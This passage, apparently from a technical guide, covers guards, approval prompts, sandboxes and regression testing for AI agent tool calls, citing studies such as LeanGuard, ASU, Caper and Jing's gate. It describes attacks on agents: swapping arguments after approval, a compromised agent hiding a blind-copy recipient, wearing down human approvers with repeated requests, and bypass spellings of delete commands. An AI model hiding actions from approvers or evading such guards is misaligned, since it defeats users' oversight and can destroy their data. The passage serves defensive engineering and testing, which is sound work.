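allow ⇔ at least one permit applies ∧ every requirement is met ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ no check ended in an error

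The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. Suppose the notes policy permits a deletion if the note is not locked, and the lookup fails because the database is down. A guard that records the failure as "locked: false" would allow the deletion. LeanGuard treats a failed lookup as an error, which stops the call.

A proof in Lean shows that whenever the guard allows a call, the call satisfies the written policy. This guarantee depends on the adapter reporting the state correctly and on every important call passing through the guard. The policy itself also has to be right.

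LeanGuard also stops calls whose effects it cannot determine. All 5,792 of these came from tests on DTap, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents against attacks. They made up 13% of the calls LeanGuard stopped during attacks and 15% of those it stopped during harmless tasks, across six of the seven domains. General shell commands were 47% of these calls, while 1,143 were financial trades and 1,082 were changes to a telephone company's records. The counts include repeated attempts, so they overstate the number of separate actions.

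The explanation given for the shell commands is that general shell execution has no complete effect plan, which suggests that LeanGuard blocks the shell tool whatever the command is. That is safe, but a coding agent would be of little use without a shell. ShellPlan treats unknown effects the same way, but it models 20 common programs in detail, so the agent keeps some use of the shell.

LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks in DTap from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The rule on unknown effects caused little of that loss. It was the first rule to block 67 of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents completed only without the guard. Most of the others needed permission to change something, which the experimenters had not granted, or came from medical tasks in which the guard had blocked the patient's registration. In the telephone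 company's tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75%.

None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded involved a tool call that changed anything. In many of them, the harm came from what the agent told the customer, which no check on tool calls can stop.

### Keeping an approval tied to one action

A person may take minutes or hours to answer an approval prompt, and the action can change in that time. If the user approves `delete plan` but the agent resumes by submitting `delete budget` with the same approval, a harness that checks only that an approval exists will delete the wrong note.

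In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten toolkits for building agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether an approval was tied to a particular call. Three tied it firmly, one tied it partly, and the other four allowed the arguments to change after approval.

Their own design, ASU, applies the same principle as ShellPlan to approvals. A gateway on a separate machine converts the call to a canonical record and stores it. The user approves the stored record on a phone, and the gateway runs it. If the agent submits the call again with different arguments, nothing runs. In scripted attacks, swapping the arguments always worked when an approval covered a whole run and never worked when it covered one exact call.

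CAVA's receipts and LeanGuard's confirmations also each cover one particular action. A LeanGuard confirmation includes the system's state and the details shown to the user, and it works only once. The guard also records each call before running it, so a single-use operation doesn't happen twice if the connection drops and the agent tries again.

Some users will want to approve similar actions in advance. ASU allows this but fixes the recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses to those on the approved card. Only the amount, up to a cap, and short pieces of text can vary. This is much narrower than an "always allow `show`" rule, but it still adds risk. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a careless approver, attacks that extended an approval to a new recipient succeeded in 70% of trials with advance permission and 30% without it, because one careless click also approved later uses.

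### What a person needs to see

The prompt should describe the action the guard will run, using the canonical form. For a command written as `remove plan`, it could look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| reason for asking | this command deletes a note | guard |
| action | delete the note "plan" | canonical form |
| can it be undone? | no | canonical form |
| original command | `remove plan` | agent |
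| agent's explanation, unverified | "Tidying up some old notes" | agent |

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this order, with the harness's own warning before the agent's words, because a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. It also recommends showing hidden characters as codes and scrolling to the end of the command, so that nothing in a long line is missed.

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes everything except the copy. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it from the agent's description but refused it when the prompt listed both recipients.

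Showing the models the actual call, rather than the agent's description alone, raised their refusal rate across 23 attacks from 30% to 98%. It also raised their refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 16%. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had put in the test messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the result supports showing the actual call to automatic reviewers more directly than to human ones.

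A person might still believe the agent's explanation over the facts shown beside it. In a simulation of such an approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when an accurate prompt included the explanation, and 5% of the time without the explanation. The simulated approver is designed to trust the agent, so the figures only measure how much the outcome depends on that trust. ASU collapses the explanation by default and labels it as untrusted.

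The prompt also has to show what names resolve to. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites security companies' reports of prompts that displayed a path inside the project while a symbolic link sent the write to another file. A user who sees only the displayed path can't tell that the write will go elsewhere.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests asking what a command touches, whether it names an exact target or a broad pattern, whether its effects are reversible, whether it could print a password or other credential, and whether a read-only command would do instead. A guard with a good canonical form can determine the first three, so the prompt should show them so that the user doesn't have to work them out from the command.

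Some commands defeat any prompt of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of running a project's setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything its code contains.

### How too many prompts weaken a guard

A strict guard prompts the user for every line it cannot parse, and Claude Code users already approve nearly all the prompts they see. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Harness designers should therefore be cautious about treating repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants a permanent rule, since the user may have stopped reading the prompts.

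Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval of every action. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. With the guard off, a harmful command runs even if the guard would have recognised it.

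A guard that held about 29 commands per session, as ShellPlan would have done with OpenHands, could easily push its users the same way. Its perfect score against attacks would then matter very little. Adding support for `cd` may improve security more in practice than closing another rare gap, because it gives users less reason to switch the guard off.

The harness can often return a held command to the agent before involving a person. If the harness explains what was wrong, the agent may find a form that passes. In tests of LeanGuard on customer-service tasks, blocked calls fell from 983 with a bare refusal to 719 when the refusal named the violated rule and gave a hint. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Letting the agent rewrite a command is safe only if each new attempt goes through the full check, because the agent may also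 look for a way around the refusal.

Limiting the number of prompts helps against an agent that deliberately wears its user down. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, attacks by repeated requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, compared with 100% without them. The rates depend on assumptions about how often a person misses a problem, but some risk remains with any approver who can make mistakes.

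### What only a sandbox can cover

The text of a command often leaves out most of what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs steps listed in a project's Makefile. In one project it deletes temporary build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command's canonical form is the same in both, so a guard can't use it to tell them apart. The guard could read the Makefile too, but the file may call other scripts or a compiled program whose effects the guard cannot predict.

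A sandbox limits which files a program can change and which networks it can reach, without having to predict what the program will do. The limits also apply to every program that program starts. When Li ran attack cases in Codex's read-only sandbox, with no "allow" rules to lift it, none of the 33 drawn from published advisories and none of the 28 that targeted the project's files made a lasting change.

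A sandbox that permits a kind of change also permits unwanted changes of that kind. In the setting that lets Codex write to the project, none of 968 attack cases changed a file outside the project, but all 20 attempts to alter ordinary project files succeeded, by design. Similarly, if the notes tool may write to its own storage, the operating system will let it delete notes as well as add them. Only a guard that interprets the tool's commands can ask for approval before a deletion.

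| Event | Can the guard stop it? | Can the sandbox stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent deletes a note that the tool may write | yes, if it recognises the deletion | no |
| a test script deletes files outside the project | only by holding every test run | yes |
| the guard misreads a command | no | yes, if the effect is outside the sandbox's limits |
| a script sends a secret to an unknown website | only by holding the script | yes, if it blocks that connection |
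| the agent deletes data in an online service it may use | yes, if it recognises the deletion | no |

A sandbox can also reduce approval prompts, because commands that stay within its limits need less review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. It also notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A sandbox that gives commands access to the user's passwords and the whole internet offers little protection against a leak.

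Wu and colleagues go further and use the sandbox to help decide whether to approve a command. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there and holds back the output. It then gives a language model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot if it doesn't. Because the model judges what the command has already done in the container, the command cannot do something different after approval.

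Wu and colleagues extended an existing test to build their own, with harmful behaviour hidden inside tools. In this test, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tools were harmless. On 682 tasks from a separate benchmark, its harm rate was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the next best system.

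Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or undo a change to a remote database, so Caper runs commands with the network disabled. A command that needs an outside service will fail unless the owner opens a connection. Restoring the snapshot cannot undo changes made through that connection, so the owner still has to decide whether to allow them before the command runs.

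## Regression tests for equivalent forms of a command

A working guard can break when its parser, its rules or the shell behind it changes. Developers catch such failures with regression tests, which rerun stored cases with known right answers after each change. A test suite for a guard on tool calls needs many spellings of each action. The notes guard would pass a suite with only one spelling per action, even though it misses five of the six deletions.

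### Generating the spellings

The suite starts from a short list of canonical actions and the verdict the owner wants for each. Suppose the owner of the notes tool wants to approve every deletion and every overwrite. Then `delete plan` should get "ask", as should `show plan to=budget`, while `list` and `show plan` should run. A program then writes each action in other forms, one class at a time:

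| Class | A form of `delete plan` |
|---|---|
| spacing | `␣delete plan` |
| case | `DELETE plan` |
| quoting | `delete "plan"` |
| alias | `remove plan` |
| wrapper | `again 1 delete plan` |
| encoding | `\u0064elete plan` inside the JSON call, where `\u0064` is the code for d |
| separator | `list;delete plan` |
| prose | `Please get rid of the note called plan` |

A tool that handles files also needs a class for paths, with relative paths, paths containing `..`, and links.

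The program should also combine classes. A guard that trims a line before splitting it catches the spacing and separator forms separately but misses `list; delete plan`, which combines them. The seven classes other than prose can each be on or off, which gives 2⁷ = 128 lines, few enough to test in full.

Each generated line must do what the suite assumes it does. One way to check this is to parse the lines back, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did for ToolRosetta, where none of the 6,764 steps failed. For a real tool, it's better to run the line and look at the result. If the suite uses the guard's own normaliser to decide which lines are equivalent, any mistake in the normaliser will also be in the expected answers.

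This approach is a kind of metamorphic testing, which *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) describes as checking relations between the inputs and outputs of several runs rather than specifying each output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions two types of test that suit a guard. In an invariance test, the output should stay the same, as it should for `delete plan` and `DELETE plan`. In a directional expectation test, the output may change only in a stated direction. The separator class needs a directional test because `list;delete plan` does more than `delete plan`. The guard's verdict on the combined command may be stricter than its verdict on the deletion alone, but not more lenient.

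A guard that allows every command would pass all the invariance tests, so the suite must also specify the correct verdict for each canonical action.

### Near-misses and benign controls

A near-miss closely resembles another line but does something different. Near-misses expose guards that normalise too much or look for dangerous words in the wrong place. Benign controls are ordinary harmless lines in unusual spellings, and a guard that holds everything fails them.

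| Line | Right verdict | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `show plan to=budget` | ask | the guard ignores the arguments |
| `show delete-later` | allow | the guard searches the whole line for "delete" |
| `show "plan; delete budget"` | allow | the guard splits at a semicolon inside quotation marks |
| `again 1 show plan` | allow | the guard holds every wrapper |
| `␣list` | allow | the guard compares raw text |

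A rule in OpenAI's Codex can list such cases under `match` and `not_match`, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. OpenAI also provides a command that reports the decision for any command line. But the listed examples test what a rule matches, which may differ from what its owner wants. OpenAI's sample rule asks before Codex views a proposed code change outside the sandbox. One of its `not_match` entries is the same kind of request with an option moved in front of the word `view`. The entry correctly records that the rule doesn't cover this form. An owner who wanted the same decision for both orders would need another rule or a better normaliser.

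### Three guards for the notes tool

The next table shows how three guards handle nine lines. The raw denylist asks for confirmation on lines that start with `delete `. The raw allowlist runs lines that start with `list` or `show ` and asks for confirmation on the rest. The third guard parses the line into typed actions and checks whether any of them deletes or overwrites a note.

| Line | Right verdict | Raw denylist | Raw allowlist | Check after parsing |
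|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete plan` | ask | asks | asks | asks |
| `␣delete plan` | ask | lets it run | asks | asks |
| `Delete plan` | ask | lets it run | asks | asks |
| `remove plan` | ask | lets it run | asks | asks |
| `show plan; delete plan` | ask | lets it run | lets it run | asks |
| `Please get rid of the note called plan` | ask | lets it run | asks | holds it as unparsed |
| `show plan to=budget` | ask | lets it run | lets it run | asks |
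| `␣list` | allow | lets it run | asks | lets it run |
| `show delete-later` | allow | lets it run | lets it run | lets it run |
| **deletions caught, of 6** | | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **right verdicts, of 9** | | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The allowlist holds every unfamiliar line, so it catches five deletions without identifying them as deletions, and it also holds `␣list` needlessly. Both raw rules let the overwriting `show` run.

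A guard that holds every line would score 7 out of 9, which is better than the allowlist. Because a useless guard can get a high overall pass rate, the suite should report harmful and harmless lines separately and require a minimum pass rate for each.

When the guard is a language model, the suite also needs a placebo like ToolRosetta's, which only adds blank space. That change alone altered 2.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts on AgentHarm. Before testing, a developer can decide how much more often the other forms may change verdicts than the placebo does, and fail the guard only if they exceed that margin. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also fixed their protocol before testing any of the changed forms.

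### Comparing verdicts with effects

So far, somebody has to know the right verdict for every line. Differential testing works it out by running the command:

1. Restore an isolated container to a known state, with no network connection and no real data.
2. Give the tool call to the unmodified guard and record its verdict.
3. Whatever the verdict, send the same text to the real executor inside the container.
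4. Record which programs started and what changed.
5. Compare the verdict with the effects that the policy prohibits.

| | The run had a prohibited effect | The run had none |
|---|---|---|
| guard allowed the call | false allow | correct |
| guard asked or denied | correct | possible false block |

The last cell is marked "possible" because a command that did nothing in this state may do harm in another. A fair test needs a container that holds the files a harmful command would damage.

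Li used this method on the eight coding agents. By running the commands, Li also found that 372 of the 4,546 candidate attacks had no prohibited effect, and left them out of the test set.

The test should check the final state and not rely on the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 56 tasks that each required one Bash command, and checked the resulting files, arguments or project history exactly. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs still returned zero, the code for success.

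They also tested their checks with a program that made a correct solution for every task, then damaged the results by deleting, changing or adding files. The checks accepted all the correct results and rejected all 197 damaged ones. A developer can do the same for the notes tool by deleting a note by hand and confirming that the monitor reports the deletion.

The test must also send commands through the same route that the product uses. QuoteBench ran each model's command twice, once directly in Bash and once through an added layer of double quotation marks, as can happen when an agent sends a command to another machine. The extra layer lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. A real remote-login program produced the same drop for seven of them and differed by no more than one task for the eighth. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes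 in shell scripts, flagged just 34.6% of the commands that failed only with the extra layer, because each was well formed until something else parsed it. A guard tested on direct Bash commands may therefore behave differently in a product that passes them through a second shell.

### Jing's tests of a typed-action gate

Jing's October 2026 study applies many of these methods to a single gate. A separate component converts each shell command into a typed action, and the gate checks that action against its rules instead of checking the shell text. If a command contains a construct the component cannot work out in advance, such as a pipe or a nested command, the component reports that instead of guessing.

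The main test is a frozen set of 61 cases. Jing ran it twice, once with a declaration of the files each command was meant to affect and once without, and the gate gave the right verdict on every case both times. Freezing the set stops an author from adjusting the cases after seeing the results. But Jing wrote the rules, the cases and the deliberate faults described below, so the same oversight could affect all three.

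#### Two spellings for every claim

Another 78 cases, in six tables, each test one mechanism. Every claim appears in at least two forms, so a rule that reacts to a command's spelling instead of its effect fails visibly. Some checks cover several rows. For example, one checks that four ways of naming a file all resolve to the same file. Every table with deliberately broken input also contains valid input that must pass.

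These tables exposed three defects:

- The test file used the pipe character to separate its columns. One case contained a pipe, so the software silently dropped the whole row, and no remaining case in any table had a pipe in it.
- Two parts of the system followed different quoting rules. A semicolon inside quotation marks fell between them, and the system neither split the line there nor judged what followed.
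- Two components filled in the same field of a typed action differently. One request got opposite verdicts depending on whether it arrived as a command line or as a structured call.

An older collection of 313 cases, which Jing had inherited from a study on Windows, caught none of them. The lost row is the most worrying because every remaining test still passed. A simple protection is to check that the number of cases run equals the number written.

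#### Deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is by putting one deliberate fault at a time into the program and checking whether any test fails. Jing made 50 faulty versions of the gate, and the tests caught 46 of them, or 92%. Five of the 46 changed only the reason the gate gave, so comparing verdicts alone would have missed them. A stricter measure counts only the faults that made the gate misjudge a case it had previously judged correctly, and by that measure the score was 24 of 50, or 48%.

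The four faults that survived show where the tests were weak:

| Fault that no test noticed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| the list of privileged tools leaves out `su`, a program for acting as another user | a case that uses `su` |
| for nested folders, the gate applies the outer folder's rule instead of the inner one's | a file for which the two rules differ |
| the gate takes a declared path as written and doesn't follow links | a declared path that goes through a link |
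| the gate ignores one of two signs that a command affects several files | a fixed set of test files, since the result depends on what is in the folder |

Deleting one decoy file from the test machine exposed the last fault and raised the score from 92% to 94%, although the gate and the cases had not changed. Results that depend on file patterns or links are therefore comparable only if the files are the same, so the suite should restore them before each run.

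#### From 25 harmful scripts to none

Jing also used 65 scripts to test whether the gate changed what happened on a machine. The gate should deny 57 of them and allow the other eight. Without the gate, 25 of the 57 had a prohibited effect. With it, none did, and all eight benign scripts ran.

| Protection | Harmful scripts that took effect | Benign scripts blocked, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 0 |
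| gate, stopping only "deny" | 0 | 0 |
| gate, stopping "deny" and "ask" | 0 | 8 |
| the same, with template lines removed first | 0 | 0 |
| AppArmor, an access control built into Linux | 8 | 0 |

The gate had to receive each script's contents, because a command such as `bash payload.sh` would have given it only a file name. But the script generator had added comments and other lines to the contents, and the gate returned "ask" for those. Stopping on "ask" therefore blocked all eight benign scripts until Jing removed the added lines. Tests without benign scripts would have shown no errors at that setting.

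AppArmor did not prevent eight effects, partly because permission to write to a folder also permits destroying its contents. The other 32 harmful scripts had no recorded effect even without the gate, so the evidence for the gate's protection comes from only 25 of the 57 scripts.

In an early run, the gate appeared to miss an attack, and its score on the frozen set fell to 59 of 61, because Jing hadn't restored a disk image after the previous run. One script also erased the results log, losing 47 rows, because the scripts could write to its folder. The results need to be stored where the tested commands cannot reach them. In 3 of 117 runs, a file changed and the monitors' before-and-after comparison could not identify the cause.

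#### Commands the parser could not handle

One of Jing's wrong predictions revealed a flaw that no existing test had caught. When a command had broken syntax, the parsing step failed but reported success with an empty list of arguments. With no arguments to check, the gate let the command through. The repaired version refuses such a command. A test suite for the notes tool should therefore include a few commands with broken syntax, such as one with an opening quotation mark but no closing one.

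After this and related changes, apparent false allows among 216 inherited cases fell from 42 to 30. Jing attributes 20 of the 30 to faults in converting the Windows cases. Only the other ten, which reflect differences between the two systems, could be gaps in the gate. A developer who reuses someone else's test cases should check that they still mean the same thing before counting failures.

### When to run the suite again

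The suite should run again whenever something changes on either side of the check:

- the guard's parser, rules, aliases or argument specifications
- the shell, the tool, or any program on the allowlist
- the operating system, its language settings or the version of Unicode
- the model, if a language model acts as the guard or translates sentences into commands

Loosening a rule needs particular care because the rule may be hiding a parser fault. Jing's gate asked for confirmation of every action for which it found no target file. When Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print text, the gate began to allow a deletion that it used to hold. A trailing space inside the quoted argument had stopped the parser from finding the deletion's target. The inherited test cases caught the change, and Jing narrowed the exception.

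Fixing faults can leave others in place or introduce new ones, as the repeated audits of ShellPlan showed. When someone reports a new bypass, the developer should first add it to the test suite and confirm that the current guard fails to catch it. Generating the other equivalent forms of that command may also reveal related gaps, such as the separators that Roo Code's first patch missed.

An upgrade to a tool needs the full differential test. Suppose a new version of the notes tool lets `show` accept an option in a shorter form. The guard's code hasn't changed, so it gives every stored line the same verdict as before, and a test that checks only verdicts still passes. Running the commands would reveal that some of them now change notes. Verdict tests are fast enough to run after every edit, since ShellPlan took a median of 0.035 milliseconds to check a command from Li's everyday set. Container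 tests are slower, so a developer could run them nightly and before each release or upgrade. The results should record the versions of the guard, the shell and the tools, so that developers can compare a later failure with earlier runs.

### What zero failures proves

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that searches the arguments of tool calls for 22 patterns of known attacks. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled one of the patterns. The researchers acknowledge that the suite isn't exhaustive and that the firewall's rules may miss new variants.

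Forty-eight successes without a failure do not prove that the failure rate is zero. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method also gives intervals that are too narrow in other small tests, and recommends a Bayesian or Wilson interval instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

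The Wilson interval contains every true failure rate *p* that is compatible with the observed rate, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. With no failures in *n* cases, this means

*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

*p* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84)

Here 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The bound for some of the clean results so far is:

| Result | Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
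|---|---|---|
| Jing's benign scripts | 8 | 32.4% |
| Jing's scripts that took effect without the gate | 25 | 13.3% |
| AEGIS's attacks | 48 | 7.4% |
| Jing's frozen cases | 61 | 5.9% |
| ShellPlan's agent runs under attack | 90 | 4.1% |
| ShellPlan's static attack cases | 4,174 | 0.09% |

To bring the bound below 1%, a tester needs at least 381 cases with no failures.

These percentages are valid only if the cases are independent random samples of the commands the guard will face, and equivalent forms are not independent. Earlier, four conversions were enough to handle 512 spellings of one deletion. A guard that passes all 512 gets an upper bound of 0.7% on its failure rate, but the test checks little more than those four conversions. If the guard lacks a fifth conversion, its failure rate on a new class of spellings could be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that small test sets made of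 related questions gave misleading intervals, even with a standard correction for the grouping. The 4,174 cases have the same weakness, since 2,685 of them are automatic mutations and Li did not remove duplicates between the six sets. A developer should therefore report results by class and count how many classes the suite covers.

The classes can also miss whole kinds of behaviour. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for agents that prevented every unsafe action in three safety benchmarks. When they tested agents with these rules on newly generated scenarios with the same tools, more than 20% of the scenarios still led to unsafe actions. The exact share may not apply to a current guard, because the main comparison used small, older models and a language model judged which actions were unsafe.

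An attacker doesn't choose commands at random. If a guard fails on one command form in a million, a random test of 4,174 forms has a 99.6% chance of finding no failure, but an attacker who knows the failing form succeeds every time. The bound is more useful for the ordinary commands of an agent that nobody is attacking, provided the tester draws the cases from real sessions.

A small tool may not need sampling. The notes tool's developer can run all 128 combinations of the seven classes. If the grammar is simple enough, a proof like the one in *Certified Splitting* covers every possible input, including those an attacker would choose, but neither exhaustive testing nor such a proof is possible for a full shell.
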